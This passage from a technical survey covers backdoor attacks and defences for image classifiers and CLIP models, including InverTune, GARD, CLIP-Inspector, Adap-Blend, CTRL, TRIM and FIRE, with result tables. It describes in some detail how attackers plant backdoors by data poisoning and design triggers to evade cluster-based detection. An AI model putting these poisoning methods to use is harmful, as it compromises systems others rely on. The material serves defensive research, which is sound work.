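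The embedding term matters most for the global triggers, whose ASR drops by 53 to 66 points without it. It probably helps by reducing overfitting, as with UNICORN's disentanglement constraint. A small weight is enough, since the overlay's ASR was still 86.72% with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The stronger mask penalty also harms global triggers more than patches.

The recovered triggers work almost as well as the real ones, with an ASR between 4 and 9 points lower for all six attacks. They resemble the real ones only for the patches, which reappear in the lower right corner of the image. For the overlay, wave and warp, Sun and colleagues describe the recovered patterns as "irregular yet distinct". InverTune can therefore activate the backdoor for global triggers, but it doesn't recover the attacker's pattern.

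### Repairing the neurons that respond

InverTune next compares the model's average activations on clean images with those on the same images carrying the recovered trigger. It selects the layers where the relative difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean across layers. In CLIP models based on ResNet, only the last of four stages stood out, while in transformer-based ones the affected layers were near the middle. Within each selected layer, InverTune uses k-means clustering to divide the neurons into two groups by how much their activation changes, and retrains only the group that changes more.

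The retraining loss has two parts. The first is a merging loss without negative pairs, which trains these neurons to respond to a triggered image as they do to its clean version. The second keeps the similarity between clean images and their texts close to its original value. Without the second part, the ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, because the neurons can satisfy the merging loss by responding the same way to every image.

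The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet, in percent.

| Trigger | Extent | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 87.73 | 0.02 | 58.21 | 56.12 |
| BadEncoder | patch | 80.13 | 1.02 | 53.10 | 55.84 |
| BadCLIP | patch | 98.36 | 0.49 | 58.32 | 55.25 |
| Noise overlay at 20% | global | 96.35 | 0.14 | 58.74 | 53.50 |
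| SIG wave | global | 82.57 | 0.28 | 58.30 | 54.27 |
| Warp | global | 96.18 | 0.09 | 58.64 | 54.76 |

The repair removes both kinds of backdoor, but it lowers clean accuracy more for the global triggers, by 3.9 to 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for BadCLIP and 2.1 for the BadNets patch. Recovering a trigger isn't always necessary. PAR, which fine-tunes CLIP on 500,000 clean pairs, lowered the overlay's ASR to 0.16% with slightly higher clean accuracy than InverTune, but it left an ASR of 17.78% against BadCLIP.

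The recovered trigger doesn't have to be very good for the repair to work. Sun and colleagues trained one BadCLIP model to resist the inversion, which lowered the recovered trigger's ASR to 63.51%. The repair still lowered the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. In a model with two backdoors, for "mushroom" and "lemon", the trigger recovered for "mushroom" also put "lemon" among the top three predictions 78% of the time. One round of repair lowered both backdoors' ASRs to 2.2% or less. A model with four backdoors needed two rounds.

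On a clean model, the perturbation pointed to a different class from run to run, such as "wool" or "desktop computer", and the triggers recovered for those classes had an ASR below 0.2%. This result is encouraging after UNICORN's false alarms, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between clean and backdoored models could help detect backdoors.

### A global trigger and the wrong class

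Wang, Cai and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the trigger's shape. They used BadCLIP to backdoor a transformer version of CLIP, with "banana" as the target. In a second model, they replaced the patch with an optimised pattern covering the whole image. The new trigger had an ASR of 93.77%.

InverTune's perturbation is itself a patch. On the original model, it made CLIP classify 76.34% of test images as "banana", so InverTune found the right target. On the model with the global trigger, it made CLIP classify 72.95% of the images as "screen" and hardly any as "banana". InverTune therefore searched for a trigger for the wrong class, and the ASR was still 72.62% after its repair. When Wang, Cai and colleagues supplied the correct target and changed nothing else, the ASR fell to 3.45%, with the same clean accuracy of 54.59%.

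So the failure came before the inversion began, since the contrastive search and the repair could handle this global trigger when given the right target. The defender would not have noticed a problem, because "screen" stood out almost as clearly as "banana" had.

BadVision, another attack with an optimised global trigger, caused a similar error. Its target was "mushroom", but "maraca" rose most, by 8.55 points, while "mushroom" gained 0.72. The repair left an ASR of 55.70%. The smaller increase would not have reliably flagged the error, because in Sun and colleagues' tests InverTune correctly identified BadEncoder's target from a rise of only 4.2 points.

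The fraction of the image the trigger covers can't be the only cause. Sun and colleagues had used their perturbation to identify the right class for the overlay, the wave and the warp. When Wang, Cai and colleagues reran InverTune on their own models, it still lowered the overlay's ASR to 1.98% and the wave's to 9.91%. In both failures, the attacker had optimised the global trigger. An optimised trigger can use patterns the encoder is already sensitive to, so planting it may change the encoder less and leave fewer weaknesses that a patch could exploit. BadVision also trains the encoder to distinguish its trigger from other adversarial noise.

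### GARD's two perturbations

Wang, Cai and colleagues then compared two kinds of perturbation on the same 256 images: a faint change to the whole image and a 32 by 32 patch in the centre. They optimised both to move each image's vector as far as possible from its clean position, without using a target class. In the BadVision model, the whole-image change raised the target's probability by 30.61 points and the patch raised it by 0.03. In a BadCLIP model, the patch raised it by 3.43 points and the whole-image change by 0.11.

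In each model, the matching perturbation raised the attacker's target more than any of the other 999 classes. The patch didn't need to match the trigger exactly, since BadCLIP's real trigger is a 16 by 16 patch in the corner. InverTune might therefore avoid some errors by using both kinds of perturbation and testing the class that each raises most.

GARD instead does without a target and a recovered trigger. For every clean image x, it creates a version x_g with a global change of at most 8/255 per pixel and a version x_p with a patch. It then trains the image encoder to minimise

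L_clip + 0.8·[1 − cos(I(x_g), I(x))] + 0.8·[1 − cos(I(x_p), I(x))]

where L_clip is CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on clean images and their texts. The other two terms merge each altered image with its clean version. They treat I(x) as fixed, so the altered image has to move. Neither has negative pairs, so the only contrastive loss in GARD serves to preserve normal behaviour. GARD creates new perturbations as the encoder changes, which allows it to find weaknesses that remain after earlier updates.

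The table compares the two defences on the transformer model, in percent. InverTune used 50,000 clean images and GARD 20,000.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, InverTune | ASR, GARD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, InverTune | Clean accuracy, GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.92 | 6.10 | 0.10 | 60.03 | 57.29 | 59.36 |
| BadEncoder patch | 99.38 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 62.94 | 58.61 | 61.66 |
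| BadCLIP patch | 99.94 | 4.70 | 0.82 | 60.58 | 57.98 | 61.01 |
| Noise overlay | 99.86 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 60.18 | 58.33 | 59.23 |
| SIG wave | 99.55 | 9.91 | 0.88 | 60.08 | 58.57 | 57.61 |
| BadVision | 99.56 | 55.70 | 0.63 | 61.30 | 57.15 | 60.39 |

GARD also kept every ASR below 1% on a ResNet-50 model. Both perturbations are necessary. BadVision's ASR was 36.63% without the global perturbation, and BadCLIP's was 99.84% without the patch.

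The table probably overstates how well GARD preserves clean accuracy, because GARD trains on labelled ImageNet images and is also tested on ImageNet. On a task that matches images with captions, where GARD trained on other data, clean accuracy fell from 81.12% to 73.45% for the wave and from 81.20% to 76.42% for BadVision.

The quality and amount of clean data also matter a great deal. With 5,000 images instead of 20,000, BadVision's ASR was 61.10%. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's ASR from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. GARD doesn't reconstruct anything, so the defender learns neither the trigger nor the target.

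### CLIP-Inspector: a search for every class

CLIP-Inspector avoids InverTune's identification step by running a search for each class on a list. For a candidate class c, it looks for a pattern δ that minimises

−average of [ sim(x + δ, c) − max sim(x + δ, k) ]

where sim is the similarity between the image and a class text, the maximum runs over the other classes k, and no pixel changes by more than 4/255. This is the margin loss from the earlier comparison. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes.

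Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for prompt tuning, a way to adapt CLIP that takes little compute and leaves both encoders unchanged. A small added network adjusts the class texts to suit each image, and the attacker plants the backdoor in this network. The trigger barely changes the image's vector, but that is enough to make the network distort the text vectors. The vectors of clean and triggered images largely overlap, while the network's outputs for triggered images form a tight cluster. A defence that looks for trigger features only in the image encoder would miss the backdoor. CLIP-Inspector works from the final similarities, so the location of the backdoor matters less. Without any changes, it also found the target in three models with overlay backdoors in the image encoder.

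It identified the target class in all ten models backdoored with a noise overlay and in eight of the ten backdoored with a warp, with one false alarm for each attack. The overlay changes pixels by 40/255 or more, ten times the limit on the recovered pattern, so here too the recovered trigger can't be the attacker's.

CLIP-Inspector runs a separate search for each class, so scan time grows with the number of classes. Scanning 50 classes takes just under an hour on a single A100 graphics card, so 1,000 classes could take up to 20 hours. CLIP-Inspector also tests only the classes on its list. The 50 candidates in the experiments always included the attacker's target, but a defender can't be sure of that in practice because CLIP accepts any text as a class.

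## Attacks that mix trigger features with clean features

Defenders who cluster a network's features to find poisoned samples rely on latent separability, and UNICORN and BTI-DBF rely on a similar division when they search for trigger features. An attacker can weaken this separation through the choice of training data alone, for example by leaving some triggered images with their correct labels. Another attack works on networks trained without labels, where the contrastive loss itself mixes the trigger with the target class.

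### Triggered images with correct labels

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of networks backdoored with six existing attacks. In every case, the poisoned samples clustered apart from the clean images of the target class. They then designed Adap-Blend, the overlay attack that defeated DBD, to prevent this separation.

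The attacker adds a Hello Kitty overlay to 300 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then labels half of them as the target class, as in an ordinary attack, and keeps the true labels on the other half.

The linear classifier used earlier for poisoned training data shows what the correct labels do. Let D be the amount the trigger adds to the "cat" score relative to the "truck" score, L an image's ordinary lead for "truck", and τ the margin that training requires. A triggered truck labelled "cat" requires

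D ≥ L₁ + τ

This sets no upper limit on D, so the trigger's signal can grow until it dominates everything else in the representation. A second triggered truck that keeps the label "truck" sets one:

D ≤ L₂ − τ

If the two trucks have leads of 2 and 5 and the margin is 1, D has to lie between 3 and 4. Combining the inequalities also gives L₂ − L₁ ≥ 2τ, which doesn't contain D, so the network has to tell the two trucks apart by their content. The attacker chose at random which images would keep their labels, so the network has no general rule to learn and has to combine the trigger with incidental details of each picture. Qi and colleagues expect the resulting features to be a more balanced mixture of trigger and content.

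A trigger this weak would often fail, so the attacker uses a stronger one after training. Adap-Blend cuts the overlay into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each poisoned sample at 15% opacity. At test time it uses the whole overlay at 20%. If the trigger's contribution is proportional to its area and opacity, it becomes 2.7 times as large. A D of 3.5 would then rise to 9.3, which is enough to outweigh either truck. Choosing the pieces at random also makes the poisoned samples differ from one another, which spreads them out in latent space.

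Adap-Patch applies the same idea to patches. Each poisoned sample carries one of four faint patches, and two thirds of these samples keep their true labels. The attacker uses two patches together at test time.

### What the cluster-based defences found

Qi and colleagues tested four defences that look for a separate group of features within each class. The strongest was SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to find outliers. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images in each attack. The silhouette score measures how clearly those images are separated from clean images of the target class, and the last column shows the ASR after repair with Neural Cleanse.

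| Attack | Trigger | Silhouette score | Mislabelled images removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR after SPECTRE (%) | ASR after Neural Cleanse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.47 | 100 | 99.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary overlay | global | 0.26 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 5.7 | 87.5 |
| Adap-Patch | patches | 0.09 | 0 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 2.2 |
| Adap-Blend | global | 0.11 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

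The other three defences did no better. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the mislabelled images in either adaptive attack, and Spectral Signature removed 10% to 13%. The setup favoured the defences. Spectral Signature and SPECTRE were given the approximate number of images to remove, and Qi and colleagues reported the better of two results for each defence, from training with and without random cropping and flipping.

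Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed every poisoned sample in the ordinary overlay attack, so the adaptive overlay had no advantage against these two defences. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, SPECTRE failed against the ordinary overlay as well. The CIFAR-10 comparison with SPECTRE is more convincing because the defence worked there against the ordinary overlay but not the adaptive one.

Both parts of the design matter. When the attack used no correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the mislabelled ones, and retraining brought the ASR down to 9.1%. When the attack included them and used the same full overlay in training and testing, SPECTRE removed only 28%, but the attack was much weaker, with an ASR of 52.1%.

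Adding correctly labelled images also lowers the attack success rate (ASR). With 200 of them, SPECTRE found nothing and the ASR was 74.1%, but with 450 the ASR was down to 56.5%. The SimCLR-based cleansing method used the same effect against a backdoor when it relabelled truck images containing the trigger as trucks.

The mixing is also incomplete. Poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues fitted the best linear boundary between them, knowing which images were poisoned. With 1,000 mislabelled images, the attack became much easier to detect because the network learned a strong trigger signal anyway. The mixing depends on how the network was trained too, since GSSD could still find Adap-Blend's poisoned samples using SimCLR's features.

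### CTRL: tying a trigger to the target class without labels

SimCLR doesn't use labels, so an attacker can't use a false label to connect the trigger to the target class. CTRL, the attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, instead connects them by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The images with the trigger make up 1% or less of the training set.

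CTRL uses a spectral trigger, which changes the image's frequencies. The attacker separates the image's colour from its brightness, describes the two colour channels as sums of waves, increases the strength of two chosen frequencies, and converts the result back into pixels. This leaves a faint pattern that survives random cropping because it repeats across the whole image.

Suppose the target class is "cat" and SimCLR pulls together two variants of a triggered cat image. The study assumes that the encoder roughly mixes the cat's vector f(x) with the trigger's vector f(r):

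f(x*) = (1 − α)·f(x) + α·f(r)

Here x* is the triggered image and α is the trigger's weight. Marking the second variant with a plus sign, the similarity that training increases is

(1 − α)²·f(x)·f(x⁺) + α²·f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)·[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The first term compares cat features with cat features, and the second compares trigger features with trigger features. The last term compares the trigger with the cat, and training can increase it by turning the trigger's vector towards the cat's. Adding the trigger to a truck image then moves the image's representation towards those of cats.

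The representation therefore has to contain both the trigger and the cat. The weight of the last term, α(1 − α), peaks at 0.25 when α is 0.5 and drops to 0.09 when α is 0.9. The encoder hardly represents a trigger that is too weak. If the trigger is too strong, the encoder represents little else and has no cat features to attach the trigger to.

The formula is only a rough approximation. If all the vectors have length 1, a mixture of two that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so the equation can't hold exactly while the trigger and cat features are separate.

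The study also proves a lower bound on the average similarity between triggered images from other classes and clean target images, under further assumptions about the encoder:

α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.1, the bound rises to about 0.55 at α = 0.78 and falls below zero by α = 0.95. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, but the experiments show that it does. As the attacker made the trigger stronger, the share of a triggered image's 100 nearest neighbours that came from the target class rose to 100% and then dropped to nearly zero. The ASR followed the same course slightly later.

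### The entanglement ratio

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, planted the same kinds of trigger in networks trained with labels and in encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, another contrastive method. For the spectral trigger and a 5 by 5 patch, the poisoned samples all came from the target class in both settings. This makes the comparison fairer than one between two unrelated attacks.

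Their entanglement ratio measures how many poisoned samples lie close to clean images of the target class. They mix equal numbers of clean images from every class with the same number of poisoned ones, then find the k nearest neighbours in this mixture of separate clean target images. The ratio is

average of (number of poisoned images among the k nearest) / k

They calculate the same share for each clean class as a comparison. The stated sample of 800 images per class can't apply to CIFAR-100, which has only 600 per class.

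Li and colleagues show the results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 as bar charts. They state one value, for MoCo on CIFAR-100, where poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours. The target class's own clean images made up about the same share, whereas random neighbours would have included about 1% from each group. In the contrastive attacks on all three datasets, poisoned images made up a much larger share than any clean class other than the target. In the supervised attacks, the poisoned images were no closer to the target class than other classes were.

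The difference arises because supervised training uses labels, which only require a triggered cat image and a clean cat image to fall on the same side of the final layer's boundary, even if their representations are far apart. In contrastive training, the attack works only if the representations are close, because the classifier later built on the encoder learns only from clean images.

### Stronger triggers and failed defences

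As the trigger got stronger, the ASR of the supervised attacks rose to around 100% and stayed there, while the ASR of the contrastive attacks rose and then collapsed. This happened with both the patches and the spectral trigger. The table gives the ASR in percent for patches of different widths.

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
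| 10 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The exact figures are uncertain, since the study elsewhere gives 33.2% for a 5 by 5 patch with SimCLR, but the collapse is far too large to be noise. The collapse also limits only the trigger used in training. CTRL reached an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker made the trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images.

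Li and colleagues then tried existing defences on both kinds of backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags training images whose loss drops unusually fast, since a trigger is normally easier to learn than an object's ordinary features. SCAn flags classes whose features fit two groups better than one. Detection figures are the percentages of poisoned or triggered CIFAR-10 images detected.

| Defence | Spectral, supervised | Spectral, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
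|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, isolating 1% of the training data | 92.8 | 2.4 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| SCAn, 0.5% false alarms | 63.0 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 28.4 |
| SCAn, 2% false alarms | 68.0 | 28.0 | 85.5 | 76.7 |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index (threshold 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |

ABL fails because the contrastive loss of a triggered cat image depends on learning both the cat and the trigger, so the loss drops about as slowly as a clean image's. SCAn never found more than 28% of the images with the contrastive spectral trigger, but with 2% false alarms it found three quarters of those with the contrastive patch. The patch was therefore easier to separate than the spectral trigger, even though Li and colleagues found entanglement for both.

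Activation Clustering gave the target class a lower suspicion score than some clean classes. Deleting about 240 of the neurons that stay inactive on clean images removed the supervised spectral backdoor, but the contrastive backdoor disappeared only after almost all the neurons had been deleted. By then, the clean accuracy was gone too.

Entanglement can't explain every failure. STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, was almost useless against both patches. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 0.8% of inputs with the contrastive patch and 2.4% of those with the supervised patch.

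### Global pixels and entangled features

A trigger that covers the whole image can still have features that are easy to separate from clean ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a warp, an artificial reflection and the SIG wave each formed a visible cluster, as SIG had done in the study of MCLDef. A small trigger can also have entangled features, as Adap-Patch and the contrastive 5 by 5 patch show. The spectral trigger shows most clearly that entanglement depends on the training as well as the trigger, because the same kind of pattern was separate from the target class in a supervised network but mixed with it in a contrastive encoder.

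Mixed features and global triggers also defeat different defences. In the table of Qi and colleagues' results, SPECTRE fails on the two attacks with mixed features, while Neural Cleanse fails on the two with global triggers. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask and doesn't check for a separate cluster, so it lowered Adap-Patch's ASR from 97.5% to 2.2%. A defender can sometimes recover a useful trigger even when the trigger's features are well hidden.

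Neural Cleanse missed the contrastive patch, giving it an anomaly index of 1.09, but entanglement may not be the reason. Its search accepts only patterns that work on nearly every image, and this patch worked on at most about half of them. The search would therefore have to find a pattern stronger than the real trigger, which would probably require a larger mask.

The same distinction applies to earlier cases. Both INACTIVE's trigger and the one in GARD's test of InverTune are global, but the latter still had usable features, while INACTIVE's is entangled with the target class.

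### Why the choice of pairs matters

A contrastive loss can separate trigger features only if some of its pairs differ in the trigger. Let c be the direction of a cat's features, r the direction of the trigger's features, and s the cosine similarity between c and r. Suppose the representation of a cat input with the trigger lies halfway between c and r.

SimCLR's positive pair consists of two variants of that image. If both variants keep the cat and the trigger in equal measure, their similarity is 1 whatever s is, so the loss does nothing to keep c and r apart. If one variant shows mostly cat and the other mostly trigger, their similarity is close to s, and CTRL works because pulling the variants together increases s.

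The similarity between the triggered cat and the clean version of the same picture is √((1 + s)/2), which is 0.71 when s is 0 and 0.95 when s is 0.8. Treating the two as a negative pair would lower s and separate the features, but making such a pair requires the trigger or a good reconstruction of it.

Choosing pairs by label doesn't solve the problem. In CTRL, the triggered cats really are cats, so a supervised contrastive loss would pull them towards the clean ones. In Adap-Blend, it would pull some triggered trucks towards cats and others towards trucks, so the trigger alone wouldn't determine which class an image moves towards. Neither loss indicates that the trigger is foreign to the picture.

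In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj (2023) argues more generally that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from features that occur naturally in it. For example, a pattern that appears only on cats could be an attack or a kind of collar. The paper therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which leads to a detection method with theoretical guarantees. Adap-Blend seems to challenge that assumption, because its correctly labelled images are meant to keep the trigger's signal weak.

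### Other layers and other measures

Clean and trigger features that mix in the last layer may still be separate in other layers. FLARE, a method for cleaning training sets, is based on the observation that separability varies between hidden layers. Checking only the last layer is especially risky in all-to-all attacks, where the trigger sends each class to a different wrong class, because the link between trigger and label is no longer easier to learn than ordinary features.

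This is a good response to attacks on supervised networks, but the evidence is less favourable for contrastive ones. Li and colleagues cut a backdoored SimCLR encoder at several points and found a similar pattern of entanglement at each, with no layer offering good clean features without the trigger. Classifiers that used more of the encoder were both more accurate and more vulnerable. Cutting the encoder early gave a clean accuracy of 64.5% and an ASR of 15.2%, while keeping all of it gave 83.1% and 86.4%.

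According to *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an adaptive attacker can easily defeat defences that measure separation by clustering or distance, but backdoored models still differ from clean ones in their latent representations. The paper's detector is meant to find that difference even under adaptive attacks.

Density is one measure that still works on contrastive backdoors. Li and colleagues noticed that triggered images lie much closer to one another than clean images of any class, even when in the middle of the target class. They removed the densest groups from a CIFAR-10 training set with 1% poisoned images. This caught 96.6% of the poisoned images along with 10.2% of the clean ones, and retraining left an ASR of 13.3%. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but left an ASR of 43.8%. A slower clustering method caught 99.6% of the poisoned images without flagging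 any clean ones, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

This result suggests that the entanglement ratio can overstate how thoroughly the features are mixed. If the poisoned images form a tight clump, a clean image close to one of them is about equally close to the others, so they can fill its list of neighbours at once. A high ratio shows that the clump is near the target class, but a density test may still find it.

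### TRIM: removing regions of the image

A defender can also ignore the suspect model's features. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, propose TRIM, which needs only the model's predictions. It divides an input into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model, fills in one region at a time from its surroundings, and checks whether the prediction changes. It then fills in every region whose replacement changed the prediction and classifies the result. TRIM has no contrastive loss. It uses a feature encoder to recognise regions it has seen before, but this encoder is independent of the suspect model.

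Entangled features shouldn't weaken TRIM much if the trigger is a patch, because removing the patch removes its effect wherever it appears in latent space. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test TRIM against Adap-Patch or CTRL. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. It did worst against input-aware triggers, where the ASR was still 16.3%.

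By default, TRIM neither checks nor fills in regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they usually contain the main object or the background. It would therefore skip a single region containing a whole-image trigger. In practice, the segmentation model would probably divide the image by its objects, so each region would contain a piece of the trigger. TRIM might remove some of the smaller pieces, but only if filling in a piece's region alone changed the prediction, and it would always leave the part of the trigger on a large background.

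Raising the limit wouldn't help much. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 2% with limits of 20% to 30% but 8.5% with no limit. Removing an overlay completely would also mean replacing the entire image.

It is unclear from the reported results how TRIM handles such triggers. TRIM lowered the ASR of a "Blended" attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.1%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels. If that applies to the blended trigger, it was a faint patch, like the "Blend" trigger in MCLDef's CIFAR-10 tests.

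## Reconstructing the shift in latent space instead of the trigger

A trigger that covers the whole image may have a much simpler effect inside the network, such as raising a few activations by about the same amount for every image. A defender who knew that shift could subtract it from the activations, or train the model to withstand it, without seeing the trigger.

### The trigger-activated change

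For an image x and its triggered version x', the trigger-activated change is

h(x') − h(x)

where h(x) is the latent vector just before the final layer. Its average over many images shows how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger. Computing it directly requires the trigger, so Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it from clean images.

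They reason that a faint trigger should cause only a small shift, which must still be enough to put any image in the target class. For each class k, they therefore look for the shortest vector s that moves every clean image into that class. If w_k holds the final layer's weights for class k, the condition is

(w_k − w_j)·(h(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image x. (The published condition leaves out the final layer's bias terms.) This is a convex problem with a single best answer, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum as Neural Cleanse's can. For each j, only the most resistant image matters, which reduces 22,500 conditions to nine for 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images.

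In a network with two activations, let the score for "cat" minus the score for "truck" be −a₁ + 2a₂. Two clean truck images have the latent vectors (3, 0) and (4, 1), so "cat" trails by 3 and by 2. The estimated trigger shift is the shortest one that brings "cat" at least level on both images, which is (−0.6, 1.2), with a length of 1.34. If the real trigger adds (0, 2), "cat" leads by 1 and by 2. The estimate is shorter than the real shift and also lowers the truck feature a₁, which the trigger doesn't change, but the two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89.

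The solution is a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j. On CIFAR-10 there are only nine of these, while ResNet-18's latent space has 512 dimensions. The estimate therefore misses any part of the real shift that doesn't change the differences between the final layer's class scores. Iwahana and colleagues still found that the estimate correlated strongly, neuron by neuron, with the real trigger-activated change.

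The method identifies the target class by comparing the lengths of the shifts for all classes. Training on poisoned samples tends to pull the target class's boundary towards the other classes, so its shift should be unusually short. In all 18 backdoored models in the main test, the target class had the shortest shift by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, it was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean, where the maximum possible with ten classes is 3. The cut-off has to change with the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 3.5 standard deviations because a clean model's shortest shift was already 2.45 below the mean. With only one clean model reported per dataset, there are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

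### Training against the shift

The repair fine-tunes the model on clean images with the loss

cross-entropy(y, g(h(x))) + β·cross-entropy(y, g(h(x) + s))

where g is the final layer, y is the true label and s is the shift found for the target class. In the example, a truck at (3, 0) must still come out as a truck after moving to (2.4, 1.2). Like MCLDef, this makes the model treat triggered and clean features alike, but it uses labels instead of a contrastive loss and needs no recovered trigger.

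The table gives the ResNet-18 results in percent, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Every ASR was at least 97% before the repair.

| Trigger | Extent | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy, before | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy, after | CIFAR-10 ASR, after | GTSRB ASR, after | TinyImageNet ASR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 93.81 | 92.03 | 10.88 | 6.78 | 0.00 |
| Trojan | patch | 94.00 | 92.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
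| Hello Kitty overlay at 20% | global | 93.29 | 91.84 | 1.69 | 7.06 | 0.01 |
| Warp | global | 93.41 | 92.39 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Input-aware | varies by image | 93.57 | 92.37 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 2.39 |
| LIRA | learned, imperceptible | 94.29 | 92.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Global triggers are no harder for this method than patches, which makes sense because it never represents the trigger in pixels. The warp and the input-aware trigger, which defeat Neural Cleanse, had the most extreme shifts on all three datasets.

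It is less clear how much the accurate reconstruction contributes. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, the average ASR was still only 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on TinyImageNet, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for the right class. They suggest this is because the random choice sometimes hits the target class, but on TinyImageNet that happens on average once in 200 steps. Training the model to withstand latent shifts in general probably accounts for much of the drop in ASR, although the random version lowered TinyImageNet accuracy by five points more than the right class did. SAU, a rival repair that doesn't estimate the shift, left lower average ASRs on CIFAR-10 (1.1%) and GTSRB (0.1%) but reduced clean accuracy by one to two points more.

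Because s stays fixed, the network could also lower the loss by making all its latent vectors longer, so that s is too small by comparison to have much effect. The real trigger's shift would grow with them, and the backdoor would survive. The low ASRs suggest this isn't a serious problem in practice, though recomputing s during the repair would be safer.

Deleting the neurons with the largest estimated changes worked much worse, leaving an average ASR of 46% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning after the deletion raised the BadNets patch's ASR back to 100%. The method also needs enough clean data. With 1% clean data instead of 5%, average accuracy on GTSRB fell from 94% to 70%. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target classes to future work.

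### FIRE: subtracting the shift at run time

FIRE, the method in *Kill it with FIRE*, leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects each triggered image as it passes through the network. If the trigger adds roughly the same vector b to every image at some layer, subtracting b there restores the clean features. In the example, (3, 2) − (0, 2) gives (3, 0), and the model again classifies the image as a truck.

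This fails if the shift varies too much between images. Suppose the example now describes an earlier layer, and the rest of the network gives "cat" a lead of −a₁ + 2|a₂|. Two truck images start at (3, 0). The trigger moves one to (3, 2) and the other to (3, −2), so the network classifies both as cats with a lead of 1. The average shift is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting the first image's shift from the second image gives (3, −4), which raises the lead for "cat" to 5.

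At the final layer, shifts can't cancel so completely. That layer is linear, so every successful trigger on a truck image has to raise the same quantity, (w_cat − w_truck)·h. This may explain why FIRE could correct input-aware triggers only near the end of the network.

The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 variant assigned to their true class. For the first five columns of results, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues estimated b from 100 images with and without the known trigger. The last column gives results for an unknown trigger, after FIRE had processed ten triggered images. Without FIRE, the percentage was at most 5.3%, and accuracy on clean images was 91% to 94%.

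| Trigger | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Unknown trigger, tenth image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 86.2 |
| Overlay | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 | 64.0 |
| Frequency pattern | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 | 67.7 |
| Warp | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 | 78.2 |
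| Input-aware | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 | 72.1 |

The overlay and the frequency pattern affect the whole image but are easiest to remove at the first layer, probably because they change the pixels in a similar way in every image. The warp's effect becomes consistent only after the second block. Later layers are often worse for correction because the network has already discarded much of the original content.

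When the trigger is unknown, FIRE needs a separate detector to flag triggered images. It then averages two estimates of b. One is the difference in latent space between the average flagged image and the average clean image. The other is the difference between the flagged images and blurred, recoloured copies of them, since blurring and recolouring tend to damage triggers more than ordinary content.

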